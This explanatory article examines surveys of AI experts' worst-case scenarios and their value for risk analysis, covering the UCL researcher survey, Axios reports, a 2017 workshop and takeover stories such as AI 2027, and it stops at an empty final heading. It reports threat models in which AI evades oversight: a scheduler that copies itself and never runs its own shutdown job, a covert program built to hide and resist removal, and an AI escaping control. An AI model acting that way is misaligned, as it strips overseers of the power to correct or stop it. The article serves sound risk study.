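# Surveys of AI experts' worst-case scenarios and their use in risk analysis

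## What a survey of worst-case scenarios is, and what risk analysis needs from it

A scenario survey asks people who build, study or govern artificial intelligence (AI) to name, describe or rate ways the technology could go badly wrong. Journalists, academics and policy researchers regularly conduct such surveys. Reporters at the news outlet Axios, for instance, privately ask almost every AI leader they meet, "What AI risk worries you most?" *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost all of them name a deadly pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly for anyone to stop. Larger surveys involve hundreds of participants and several rounds of questions.

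Risk analysts, who assess how much danger an activity carries and what would reduce it, can use such answers as input. The pathogen answer gives them less information than it seems to. Axios adds that the scenario is plausible but not likely, a judgement the question did not ask for. Although nearly all the AI leaders gave this answer, it does not establish how many people would die or what they would have named second.

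### The basic terms

A scenario describes a course of events leading from the present to a stated outcome. Industrial safety has the clearest examples. *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a set of teaching slides for engineers by Haugen and Rausand, describes a gas leak in a process plant. Gas escapes from a flange and a detector sounds the alarm, but the shutdown system fails to cut the flow and the gas ignites. The firefighting system puts the fire out within about an hour. Nobody is hurt, but the plant loses 20 days of production. An engineer can see from this which safeguards worked and which one to fix.

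*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for the same detail for AI: the initiating hazard, the conditions it needs, the intermediate events in causal order, the points at which safeguards may hold or fail, and the final harm. The phrase "a killer pathogen" names a hazard and implies a harm, but leaves out the steps between them.

A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and why defences fail. Touzet and colleagues use the term only when an adversary, such as a criminal or a terrorist group, intends the harm. AI safety researchers also apply it to accidents and to AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them.

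An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, which is a much higher bar than the ordinary sense of "catastrophe". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counts a harm as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion, among other criteria. The Covid-19 pandemic exceeded both thresholds but was not an existential catastrophe. Anyone comparing percentages from different surveys first has to check which definition each survey used.

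The informal term p(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It has no agreed definition. Some people mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The term reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a researcher's resignation post from the AI company Anthropic drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several estimates from that debate. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had earlier given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Their numbers could differ even if they agreed about everything, because only Hubinger specified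 an outcome and a deadline.

### Risk as a set of triplets

Risk analysis has a standard way to set out what an analyst must know. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced the work to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario *s* therefore comes with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the three together form a risk triplet. The risk of a course of action is the whole set of triplets:

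R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …, ⟨s_N, p_N, x_N⟩}

Suppose a city's water utility plans to let an AI system control its treatment plant for ten years. The utility's analysts come up with three scenarios, at most one of which can occur.

| Scenario | Probability over ten years | Damage | Probability of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system misreads a faulty sensor and stops the plant for a day | 30% | $1 million | 33.1% |
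| The system fails after staff have forgotten how to run the plant by hand, and the outage lasts two weeks | 3% | $50 million | 3.1% |
| An intruder takes over the system and poisons the supply | 0.1% | $1.5 billion | 0.1% |

The last column adds up the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotting these totals against damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. They insist on keeping the curve, but people commonly multiply each probability by its damage instead. Here that gives $1.5 million for both the two-week outage and the poisoning, even though the utility could probably pay for the outage and the poisoning would ruin it. Kaplan and Garrick object to "probability times consequence" because it equates rare disasters with frequent nuisances, and they argue that no single number is enough to convey a risk.

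Without probabilities, a list of scenarios and their damage describes what Kaplan and Garrick call a hazard, as distinct from a risk. They compare crossing the ocean in a rowboat with crossing it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. The ocean is the same hazard for both, but the risk is great in the rowboat and small on the liner. If a survey asked passengers for the worst case, those on both vessels would say that the boat sinks and everyone drowns. However many people contribute to it, a collection of worst cases shows what can go wrong, and perhaps how much damage it would do, but not how likely it is.

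A bare p(doom), by contrast, is a likelihood with no scenario attached. It corresponds to one point at the far end of the risk curve and doesn't show which safeguard would lower that likelihood. Touzet and colleagues argue more generally that a comprehensive picture of risk requires scenarios as well as estimates, and that scenarios alone cannot support decisions that involve trade-offs.

Missing scenarios are harder to notice. If the utility's analysts had never thought of the intruder, their table would have two rows and would look just as complete. The estimated probability of a billion-dollar loss would drop from 0.1% to zero, and the average expected loss from $3.3 million to $1.8 million, though nothing at the plant had changed. Critics made a similar complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents. They argued that any list of scenarios is finite,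 and that the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody has listed.

Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and proposed adding a row, "other", for everything not on the list. They also noted that the analysis of every alternative to building reactors is incomplete in the same way, so the objection alone is not enough to rule out reactors. The extra row is now routine, and TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still teaches it because any analysis has infinitely many possible scenarios. In a survey, it appears as a catch-all option, "other scenarios". Omitting this option implicitly gives unlisted scenarios a probability of zero, and people who work from the list tend to underrate whatever is missing.

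The extra row, for unlisted scenarios, still needs a probability. Kaplan and Garrick suggest using the one piece of evidence that always exists, which is that no unlisted scenario has happened yet. The strength of that evidence depends on the length of the record. If events of some kind occur at an average rate of φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). At a rate of one per hundred years, the chance of a thousand years without an event is about 1 in 22,000, so a record that long is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Five years without an event would occur 95% of the time at the same rate, so a five-year record is almost no evidence of a lower one. Nuclear engineers can pool many years of operation across many similar plants, but advanced AI has a short record, and the systems people worry about most are more capable than the ones that produced it.

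### Five questions that sound alike

"What is the worst that could happen?" can mean several things, and safety engineers have separate names for some of them. Haugen and Rausand define the worst-case scenario as the physically possible scenario with the most severe consequences, regardless of likelihood. The worst credible scenario is the most severe one that an analyst finds plausible. A reference scenario represents a group of scenarios that the analyst considers likely. In surveys about AI, the question can also mean what worries the respondent most, or which scenario is most probable if a catastrophe has already occurred.

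A hypothetical respondent is an engineer who tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She answers all five questions honestly, with the next thirty years in mind.

| Question | Her answer | Her probability that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| What is the worst outcome you can imagine? | Machines that copy themselves destroy all life on Earth | 1 in 100,000 |
| What is the worst outcome you find plausible? | AI systems escape human control and kill everyone | 1% |
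| What worries you most? | Someone uses AI to make a pathogen that kills tens of millions | 3% |
| What bad outcome is most likely? | AI-run fraud costs ordinary people billions of dollars a year | 95% |
| If AI causes an existential catastrophe, how did it most likely happen? | A small group uses AI to make its rule over the world permanent | 2% |

She has not contradicted herself. She worries more about the pathogen than about extinction because she thinks the pathogen is three times as likely and her job is to help prevent it. She doesn't worry about fraud, even though it is nearly certain.

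The last row is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the thing assumed. The engineer gives 2% to permanent rule by a small group, 1% to extinction by AI systems out of control, and 1% to all other existential catastrophes together, including her self-copying machines. Her p(doom) is therefore 4%. Given an existential catastrophe, the probability that it took the form of permanent rule is 2% divided by 4%, or 50%. A newspaper that printed "expert sees 50% chance of AI dictatorship" would overstate her 2% estimate by a factor of 25. The pathogen is excluded from this calculation because humanity could recover from tens of millions of deaths.

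Real surveys show a similar gap between the risks that worry experts most and those they rate most severe, so the first are a poor guide to the second. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about the severity of 24 AI risks and which three concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 8th among the top concerns and 20th by severity. Part of the difference may arise because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their top three from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's field may be more salient, or that the severity scale did not fully capture the experts' concerns.

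### Four forms of scenario survey, and why anyone asks

Scenario surveys take four main forms.

- Some ask for a one-line answer, as O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, did when they put the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" to more than 4,000 researchers.
- Others ask for a written scenario, a story that runs from the present to the bad outcome and has to say what happens in between.
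- A third kind gives respondents a fixed list of scenarios and asks them to divide probability among them, often on the assumption that AI has already caused a catastrophe.
- In a Delphi study, such as that of Saeri and colleagues, experts rate a list of risks over several anonymous rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own.

Each form provides different parts of the triplet. A one-line answer usually only names a scenario. A written scenario describes the course of events and the damage. A fixed list gives likelihoods, though often only conditional ones. Repeated ratings can cover both likelihood and severity, but for broad categories such as "weapons and cyberattacks", which each include many different courses of events.

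A question about the overall probability of disaster fits none of these forms because it doesn't specify a path to the disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain and varied their views are.

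Analysts can estimate how often a turbine will trip from how often similar turbines have tripped, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Touzet and colleagues add that tests under anything close to real-world conditions are intractable. Analysts are therefore left with expert elicitation, which Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines as seeking carefully reasoned judgements from experts about an uncertain quantity or process in their field, often as probability distributions. A quick reply to a reporter does not come close to meeting this definition.

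Kaplan and Garrick accepted probabilities based on judgement. They used "frequency" for what can be counted over repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. To give the numbers a common meaning, they imagined a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who puts the chance of an event at 10% is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower. This defines what the person means by 10%, but the estimate can still be wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher who himself puts the danger at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess". Morgan's warning that elicitation is no cheap alternative to doing the science applies to all four forms.

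## What researchers say when asked what worries them most

Two groups of people who work on AI have given very different answers to almost the same question. Nearly all the AI leaders whom Axios reporters question in private name a killer pathogen. The researchers who replied to O'Donovan and colleagues named about fifty kinds of worry, none in more than 11% of answers, and only 3.4% named existential risk. Part of the gap comes from who answered and how the question was worded. How the answers were sorted into categories also matters, more than is apparent from the 3.4% figure.

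### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) suspected that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate about AI, and wanted to know whether those voices represent researchers in general. They published their first findings in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) and their paper on researchers' worries in March 2026.

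No ready-made list of AI researchers existed, so the team built one from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them. They collected 43,325 papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing posted between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 authors. The team picked 99,516 of them at random and sent each an invitation and two reminders, without offering payment.

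The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Of those invited, 7,595 people (7.6%) started it and 5,318 (5.3%) finished. The paper gives 7.6% as the response rate. The team kept only completed surveys with recorded consent, which left 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

About three-quarters of the 4,260 respondents worked at universities or research organisations, 71% had a doctorate and 81% were men. They came from 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%). The survey was available only in English, which may help explain the low Chinese share.

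The open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" received 3,718 responses. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful and assigned the responses to categories, called codes, by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of the responses into 65 codes. After discussion, the team settled on 51, including codes for irrelevant and unclassifiable responses, and applied them to the full set. Each response could receive up to three codes. The published shares add up to about 137%, so the average response received about 1.4 codes.

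Malicious use, meaning deliberate harm by criminals or other members of the public, came first with 10.6%. Misuse, which the team defined as incorrect or inappropriate use, followed with 9.9%, then misinformation with 8.8% and job loss with 7.1%. Existential risk came 16th with 3.4%, or about 126 people.

Many of these answers are vague. Karanam, who did most of the coding, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of those who worried about misuse described a specific case. Most did not say who would misuse AI, whether the misuse would be deliberate, or what would result. A risk analyst would have to invent most of the details to turn such an answer into a scenario.

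The same researchers were also given a list of harms and could tick as many as they liked. According to Tech Brew (2025), 77% ticked misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% cybercrime. On the open question, which allowed only one answer, 8.8% named misinformation and 4.0% privacy. A list also reminds people of harms they might not have thought of. So 8.8% is the share of researchers who put misinformation first, and the share who see it as a harm is nearly nine times as large. There could be a similar gap between the researchers who put existential risk first and those who worry about it at all, but a question that allows one answer can't show how large it is.

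### How the coding shapes the headline

The 3.4% covers only the answers the team coded as "existential risk". Four other codes also include answers about very capable AI or the loss of human control. Several of these answers mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or beats humans at most tasks. "Alignment" is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions.

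| Code | Share of answers | An answer with this code |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | People use AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with their interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI" |
| Safety | 1.6% | AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety" |
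| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans lose power as AI systems become more capable and general |

The shares for the five codes add up to 12.0%, more than the share for malicious use. That total is an upper bound, because an answer with two of these codes is counted twice. The lower bound is 4.0%, which would be the combined share if every answer with any of the other four codes also had the code "alignment and control". The true share is probably near the top of the range. O'Donovan and colleagues combined malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use in the same way. Those four shares add up to 26.8%, and the team found that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of the codes, so double counting added only about two points. If answers overlap to a similar degree here, the combined share is about 11%.

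Both 3.4% and 11% are imprecise counts of the people whose top worry is an existential catastrophe. The 11% includes answers that have little to do with one. Calling AGI "the most interesting one" hardly expresses a fear, and a hospital could rely on badly aligned software without endangering humanity. Other answers arguably belong in the 3.4% but were left out. A lasting loss of human power over the future fits the usual definition of an existential catastrophe, but it was coded separately. Another answer, coded under "environment", expressed the fear that AI could worsen global warming "to the point society fails".

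Merging codes makes any topic look bigger. Power concentration, inequality, profit-driven development and tech companies come to as much as 13.0% if they are counted as a single worry about who owns AI and who gains from it. The regrouping therefore undermines claims about rank, but it doesn't prove that researchers worry most about losing control. Karanam points out that existential risk missed the top ten, but the table splits fears about advanced AI among five codes. It keeps malicious use in one, even though the sample answer for that code mentions criminals, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations.

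The choice of codes can move the 3.4% figure by more than eight percentage points. By comparison, if the 3,718 people were a random sample of AI researchers, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 0.6 points. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the codes, and argues that people who know the debates about AI can catch distinctions that software misses. That seems right, but the usual check is to have a second person code the same answers independently and to publish how often the two agree. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report an agreement rate, which would have been useful for a pair like "misuse" and "malicious use", since the sample answer for plain misuse, about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", could also be read as malicious use.

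The headline figure also combines people who expect very different futures. Asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. Even among those who agreed, only 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. People who think AGI may never arrive have little reason to worry about it, so a sample with more people who consider it inevitable would probably have produced a higher figure for existential risk.

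### Do researchers see AI as a normal technology?

Because so few people named existential risk and so many named everyday uses of AI, O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. They take the phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Karanam goes further, answering "Our survey suggests not" to the question of whether researchers are concerned about an existential threat.

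The problem with both claims is that we can infer little about a person's probability estimates from their top worry. Imagine 100 researchers who each give AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction but worry most about something more personal, such as their children's job prospects. The UCL survey would record 0% for existential risk. Now imagine 100 others who put the chance at 0.1% but name extinction because so much is at stake. The survey would record 100%, although this group thinks extinction is 50 times less likely.

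Some researchers seem to see some chance of extinction from AI but worry more about other things. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the head of the survey series that asks researchers for these probabilities, reports a 2023 median estimate of 5% for extinction or something similar, and adds that researchers commonly express more concern about other issues. The two surveys reached different samples, so they can't show how many people hold both views; that would require asking the same people both questions.

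Also, 51% of respondents believe AGI is inevitable, which is in some tension with the idea that researchers don't see AI as a potential superintelligence but doesn't flatly contradict it. The team didn't define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so a respondent could think it inevitable but centuries away. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher could consistently believe that AGI will come and that today's systems are ordinary software.

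Some answers express the normal-technology view outright. The respondent who wrote about criminals and armies added that "super intelligent gone-rogue AI" was not the problem. Others complained that people treat a set of statistical methods as intelligent, or talk about AI as if they lived in a science-fiction film. Most of these complaints fell under two codes, hype and public misunderstanding of AI, which cover at most 10.5% of answers.

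The other answers are harder to interpret. A fear of malicious use could mean fake product reviews or an engineered pandemic. The sample answer on jobs predicts massive unemployment and warns that this time "there may be no way out". People don't usually talk about a normal technology that way.

Only 9% of respondents thought that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, but people can expect both great benefits and great dangers. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues discuss, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

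The UCL survey shows that most researchers worry first about the ways people use AI, which is useful evidence against the assumption that the whole field is preoccupied with extinction. But O'Donovan and colleagues also advise policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". To support that advice, they would need to know how likely and how severe the future risks are, and they can't learn that by asking researchers what worries them most.

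### The private question to AI leaders

In July 2026, Axios reported that AI leaders' "biggest private fear" was someone with bad intentions using an advanced model to help create a deadly disease before governments and companies have good enough means to detect and stop it. Another Axios round-up, from September 2026, divides experts' fears into two broad paths, people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. The leaders' fear belongs to the first, since the danger comes from a person using AI as a tool.

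| | UCL survey | Axios' private question |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 3,718 authors of AI papers, mostly at universities | AI "architects and leaders" whom reporters meet, number unknown |
| Wording | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | "What AI risk worries you most?" |
| Date | June and July 2024 | Published July 2026, period of asking unknown |
| Setting | Online form | Private conversation with a reporter |
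| Names | Not published | Not published, but known to the reporter |
| Record | Share for each code, with sample answers | No counts, no transcripts, no list of other answers |
| Result | Widely spread, with malicious use first at 10.6% | "Almost all" name a killer pathogen |

The difference in wording affects the answers somewhat. Asking for "one thing" lets respondents raise any kind of complaint, and those in the UCL survey mentioned hype, the cost of computing and the possibility that progress might stall. Asking "what AI risk" directs them towards harm. Coding also affects the results. The UCL team had no separate code for biological weapons, so they would probably have counted an answer like "killer pathogen" as malicious use, and the published table would not show it separately.

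Wording and coding cannot explain the whole gap, though. Even if every answer under malicious use, misuse and existential risk had been about a pathogen, which the sample answers rule out, the total would be at most 23.9%, far from "almost all".

The two groups probably do differ, but working in industry does not seem to be enough to explain the difference. Karanam reports that about the same share of academic and industry researchers named existential risk. The difference may come from leading an AI company. A chief executive has to answer for what strangers do with the company's model, while most people who publish AI papers never release a product to millions of people. There were also two years of progress between the UCL answers and the Axios article, and some researchers might answer differently now.

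Agreement among leaders is also weaker evidence than agreement among strangers, because leaders know one another and follow the same discussions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 urging the US Congress to require screening of sales of synthetic materials that could be used in bioweapons. Axios also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta as signatories. Signing shows that these five take the danger seriously enough to say so in public, but not that they rank it above every other risk, since people also sign letters about their second and third worries.

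Privacy may have made the Axios answers more candid, but leaders could still have softened them because they were talking to a reporter. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the public argument of September 2026, wrote in a post quoted by The Washington Times (2026) that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, leaders who fear that AI itself could kill everyone may prefer to tell a journalist about a terrorist with a test tube, because that sounds more sensible. They could answer differently in a truly anonymous survey.

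Leaders may also have business reasons for giving this answer. Axios notes that a leading lab can build safeguards into its models, whereas anyone can adapt an openly available model outside any regulation. Fear of home-made pathogens therefore supports rules that would burden some of the big labs' competitors most. This doesn't prove the leaders are insincere, and Wang's company has long released open models. But an analyst can't examine whether business interests influenced the answers without seeing the individual answers and the reasons people gave for them.

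For risk analysis, the Axios result is a good reason to include an AI-assisted pandemic among the scenarios and examine it closely, but it should not go into a calculation as a frequency. "Almost all" could mean nine people out of ten or ninety out of a hundred, and Axios does not report what the exceptions said. Their answers might be more useful, because they could have thought of something the others overlooked.

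### Panels of five and journalists' round-ups

News outlets often ask a handful of experts and print every answer. In October 2025 The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*). Startup Daily, a news site for Australian start-ups, ran the same panel as *We asked 5 experts if AI is an existential risk* (2025), and its headline gave the result as a percentage, "60% said no".

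The percentage is arithmetically correct but almost meaningless. Even if The Conversation had drawn its five experts at random from all AI researchers, three noes out of five would be compatible with a true share of noes anywhere between about 15% and 95%, at the 95% confidence level. The sample was also far from random, since Snoswell and the other four all worked at Australian institutions, in fields ranging from computational intelligence to digital ethics. And because the question was yes-or-no, someone who puts the risk at 2% could honestly give either answer, depending on whether 2% seems like a lot.

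A panel like this can show that informed people disagree and what reasons they give, because an editor invites people whose views are already known to differ. Five researchers drawn at random would often miss a rare view. If 3.4% of researchers worry most about existential risk, a random panel of five would include none of them 84% of the time. A survey the size of UCL's, by contrast, would have about a 98% chance of picking up a worry that only one researcher in a thousand holds. Because the editor selects panelists for their differences, the share of them who hold a view doesn't show how common it is among researchers.

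The same caution applies to lists of p(doom) estimates. Axios' September round-up includes Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99%, Elon Musk at about 20%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, who considers AI doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust. These people are on the list because they are famous and have given quotable answers. An average of their numbers would mostly reflect whom the reporter chose to quote.

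Some compilations are organized by scenario rather than by person. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, reduces the scenarios in circulation to five and orders them roughly from vaguest to most precise, which he argues is also the order from least to most probable.

The vaguest entry is that a superintelligence would kill everyone by some means humans can't foresee. This works much like the catch-all option, and vagueness alone is an odd reason to rank it least probable. Walsh also doubts it because superintelligence may not arrive for some time.

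The next scenario is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns all available matter, including people, into them. Walsh objects that intelligence is not the same as power. He points out that paperclip factories need planning permission, and that opponents would go to court or stand in front of the bulldozers. A likely reply is that a system able to escape human oversight would be unlikely to seek permission. Even so, the objection is more useful to an analyst than another feared scenario, because it shows which safeguards would have to fail.

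*A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press round-up published by ABC News in September 2026, covers nuclear war, engineered disease and AI systems that act without human authorisation. On nuclear war, it cites researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who concluded that AI could not at present bring about the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards. That could change if militaries built AI models into the chain of decisions, or if a model gained unauthorised access. This is useful for risk analysis because it identifies a barrier and two ways around it, and analysts can check each year whether either has become more likely.

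The reporters chose these scenarios because people discuss them widely, so the selection doesn't show how many researchers believe any of them. They also quote Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, who calls the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and suspects that AI companies like them because they help with recruitment. Even Coxon, who takes the danger very seriously, admitted in a post quoted by ABC News to finding it hard to explain concretely how AI would wipe people out.

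## Scenarios written out in full, and how they have compared with events

A respondent who gives a one-line answer can skip the part that Coxon found hard to explain, but someone who writes a full scenario has to say what happens first, what happens next and why nobody stops it. AI researchers have written such scenarios for about a decade, at workshops, on forums and more recently as full-time work, so the earliest can now be compared with events.

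### The 2017 workshop in Arizona

In February 2017, some 40 scientists, cybersecurity experts and policy specialists spent a weekend at Arizona State University discussing the worst things AI could do. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the physicist Lawrence Krauss and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn organised the meeting, according to *Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes*, a short account by CSER, a Cambridge research centre that took part. According to a Bloomberg report on the news site TechCentral, participants had to submit worst cases as homework. Each scenario had to be set 5 to 25 years ahead and rely on technology that existed or looked possible.

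Krauss (2017), in *Adverse Outcomes & Teams for Origins Project Scientific Workshop*, told participants that the organisers had combined the write-ups with other ideas, including their own, into six areas: market manipulation, propaganda and faked identities, accidental war, cyberattacks, AI systems that grab resources, and a slow loss of human control over society. The list therefore can't show which worst cases participants feared most, although Bloomberg wrote of "winning" nightmares.

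In each area, a red team looked for ways to make the outcome more harmful, longer or harder to stop. A blue team looked for early warning signs and for ways to prevent the outcome or limit the damage. After a ten-minute introduction, each team had 15 minutes to speak, and everyone then had 45 minutes to argue.

Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, led the workshop's session on cyberattacks. *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the workshop booklet from Arizona State University, describes a scenario in which a government builds a program to work inside an enemy's closed network. Its makers can rarely send it orders there, so they let it choose its own actions and design it to hide and resist removal. Criminals might later obtain the technology, or the program might misjudge its surroundings and take down a flight control centre. Once the program is loose on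 the internet, removing it could be prohibitively expensive.

The blue team answered that such an attack would need a lot of computing power and communication, which defenders could detect. The red team replied that attackers could hide this activity behind something harmless, such as an addictive video game. John Launchbury, who directed an office at DARPA, the US military's research agency, told Bloomberg that the defenders had not done well, but the booklet lists him on the red team. The defenders also had one scheduled half-hour meeting to prepare, so their poor showing is weak evidence that no good defence exists.

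The market scenario came from Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Michigan Engineering's *Wellman participates in AI doomsday prevention workshop* confirms that the organisers chose it. Traders already cheat by misleading others about market conditions. Wellman worried that AI would let them do it faster, on a larger scale and in constantly changing ways. The blue team suggested identifying manipulators the way malware is identified, using a database of known tricks. Wellman thought this could be useful in finance. However, it would do little against a system that keeps inventing new tricks, and the booklet specifically warns of manipulation that evades known detection methods.

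In the most precise entry, a technology company trains a program to assign computing jobs to machines so that the jobs finish as soon as possible. The program does well in tests on a fixed set of machines. A few months after launch, it runs short of memory, and an engineer switches it to a setting that lets it use more machines. The program can now finish jobs sooner by giving itself more computing power, so it starts more and more copies of itself. In a more severe version, the engineers submit a job to shut the program down, but it never assigns that job to a machine, and staff have to switch off every server by hand.

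An engineer reading this story knows to review the decision to change the setting. The market entry doesn't identify a decision to review. In the booklet, it consists of a description of a danger, followed by a question about which costly scenarios participants should expect, so it is still a hazard in Kaplan and Garrick's terms.

According to CSER, the workshop produced ideas for further work on AI and cybersecurity and for new regulation of automated finance and healthcare. Several participants, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, later co-wrote a widely read report on malicious uses of AI.

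### Stories from forums and research groups

The *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), run by AI Impacts, the group behind the survey series on researchers' probabilities, asks writers to draft a plausible history of the future, invite comments on its realism, revise it, and repeat until the objections subside. The project aimed partly to check whether abstract views about AI, both hopeful and fearful, could be made concrete and believable.

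AI Impacts' *Vignettes Workshop* (2021), the invitation to a two-day online session that June, gives examples of the kind of comments sought. One is "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Another is a request to explain why twenty nations in a story would promise not to build a certain kind of AI, and how that would work. A reader replied to the invitation with a story in which AI makes persuasive ideologies so easy to produce that politics overwhelms science. Chip-making declines, the technology is lost, and many years of stagnation pass before society is ready for scientific thinking again. Few people would describe this course of events if a reporter asked them for the worst case, but the story includes no dates, countries or companies.

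AI Impacts did not try to make an unbiased selection. Its wider list, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, mixes workshop drafts with mainstream entertainment. A theme could be the most common in such a collection simply because it makes the best story.

In April 2022, Yitz asked for a list of concrete stories about AI taking over on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post (*List of concrete hypotheticals for AI takeover?*, 2022). The three answers pointed to the AI Impacts collection, a recent short story by Gwern, and a post that its author had been writing at the same time. Joseph Miller, who had recommended Gwern's story, complained that every story he had read felt "surprisingly abstract". His own version was a loop in which a coding model improves its own code, trains a new version, tests it and repeats. The last step was to wait "until it is amazing / you are dead".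 Miller specified the programming steps but didn't explain how people would die, an omission common across the genre.

There are many more stories now. LessWrong's *AI Risk Concrete Stories* lists nearly fifty posts, although some are not stories, including a podcast episode and a news article about Rishi Sunak meeting Joe Biden. The highest-rated is *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, which the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer posted in February 2025. In the story, an AI called U3 escapes control, and most of humanity dies from an engineered organism and conventional war. Clymer presents it as a nightmare and not a prediction, so the absence of an AI takeover by February 2027 would not prove him wrong.

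### How the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most elaborate story of this kind. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, according to the project's *About Us* page. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

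The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They say they weren't aiming for a particular ending. In the first ending they reached, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point.

AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing governments, companies and other parties. Players have included staff of the leading AI companies, congressional aides and journalists. The exercise starts at the point the scenario reaches in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project starts there because it considers this the last point at which the story is "anywhere close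 to a robust prediction". Most exercises end with superintelligence, all include cyberattacks, and a few escalate to a world war.

Players in these games can find moves that an author would have missed. Every game begins after the superhuman coder has arrived, so the games can't test whether it will arrive in 2027. The outcomes also depend on who is playing and what the organisers told them, so "most games end with superintelligence" is not an estimate of how likely superintelligence is.

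As a separate check, hundreds of outsiders reviewed the text, including Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about rapid AI progress. The project also offered $100 for each error found, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. It cites Clymer's story as one that would have earned the $2,500. Paying for rival scenarios makes sense because reviewers of a draft tend to correct its details and leave its basic assumptions alone.

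### What a written story adds

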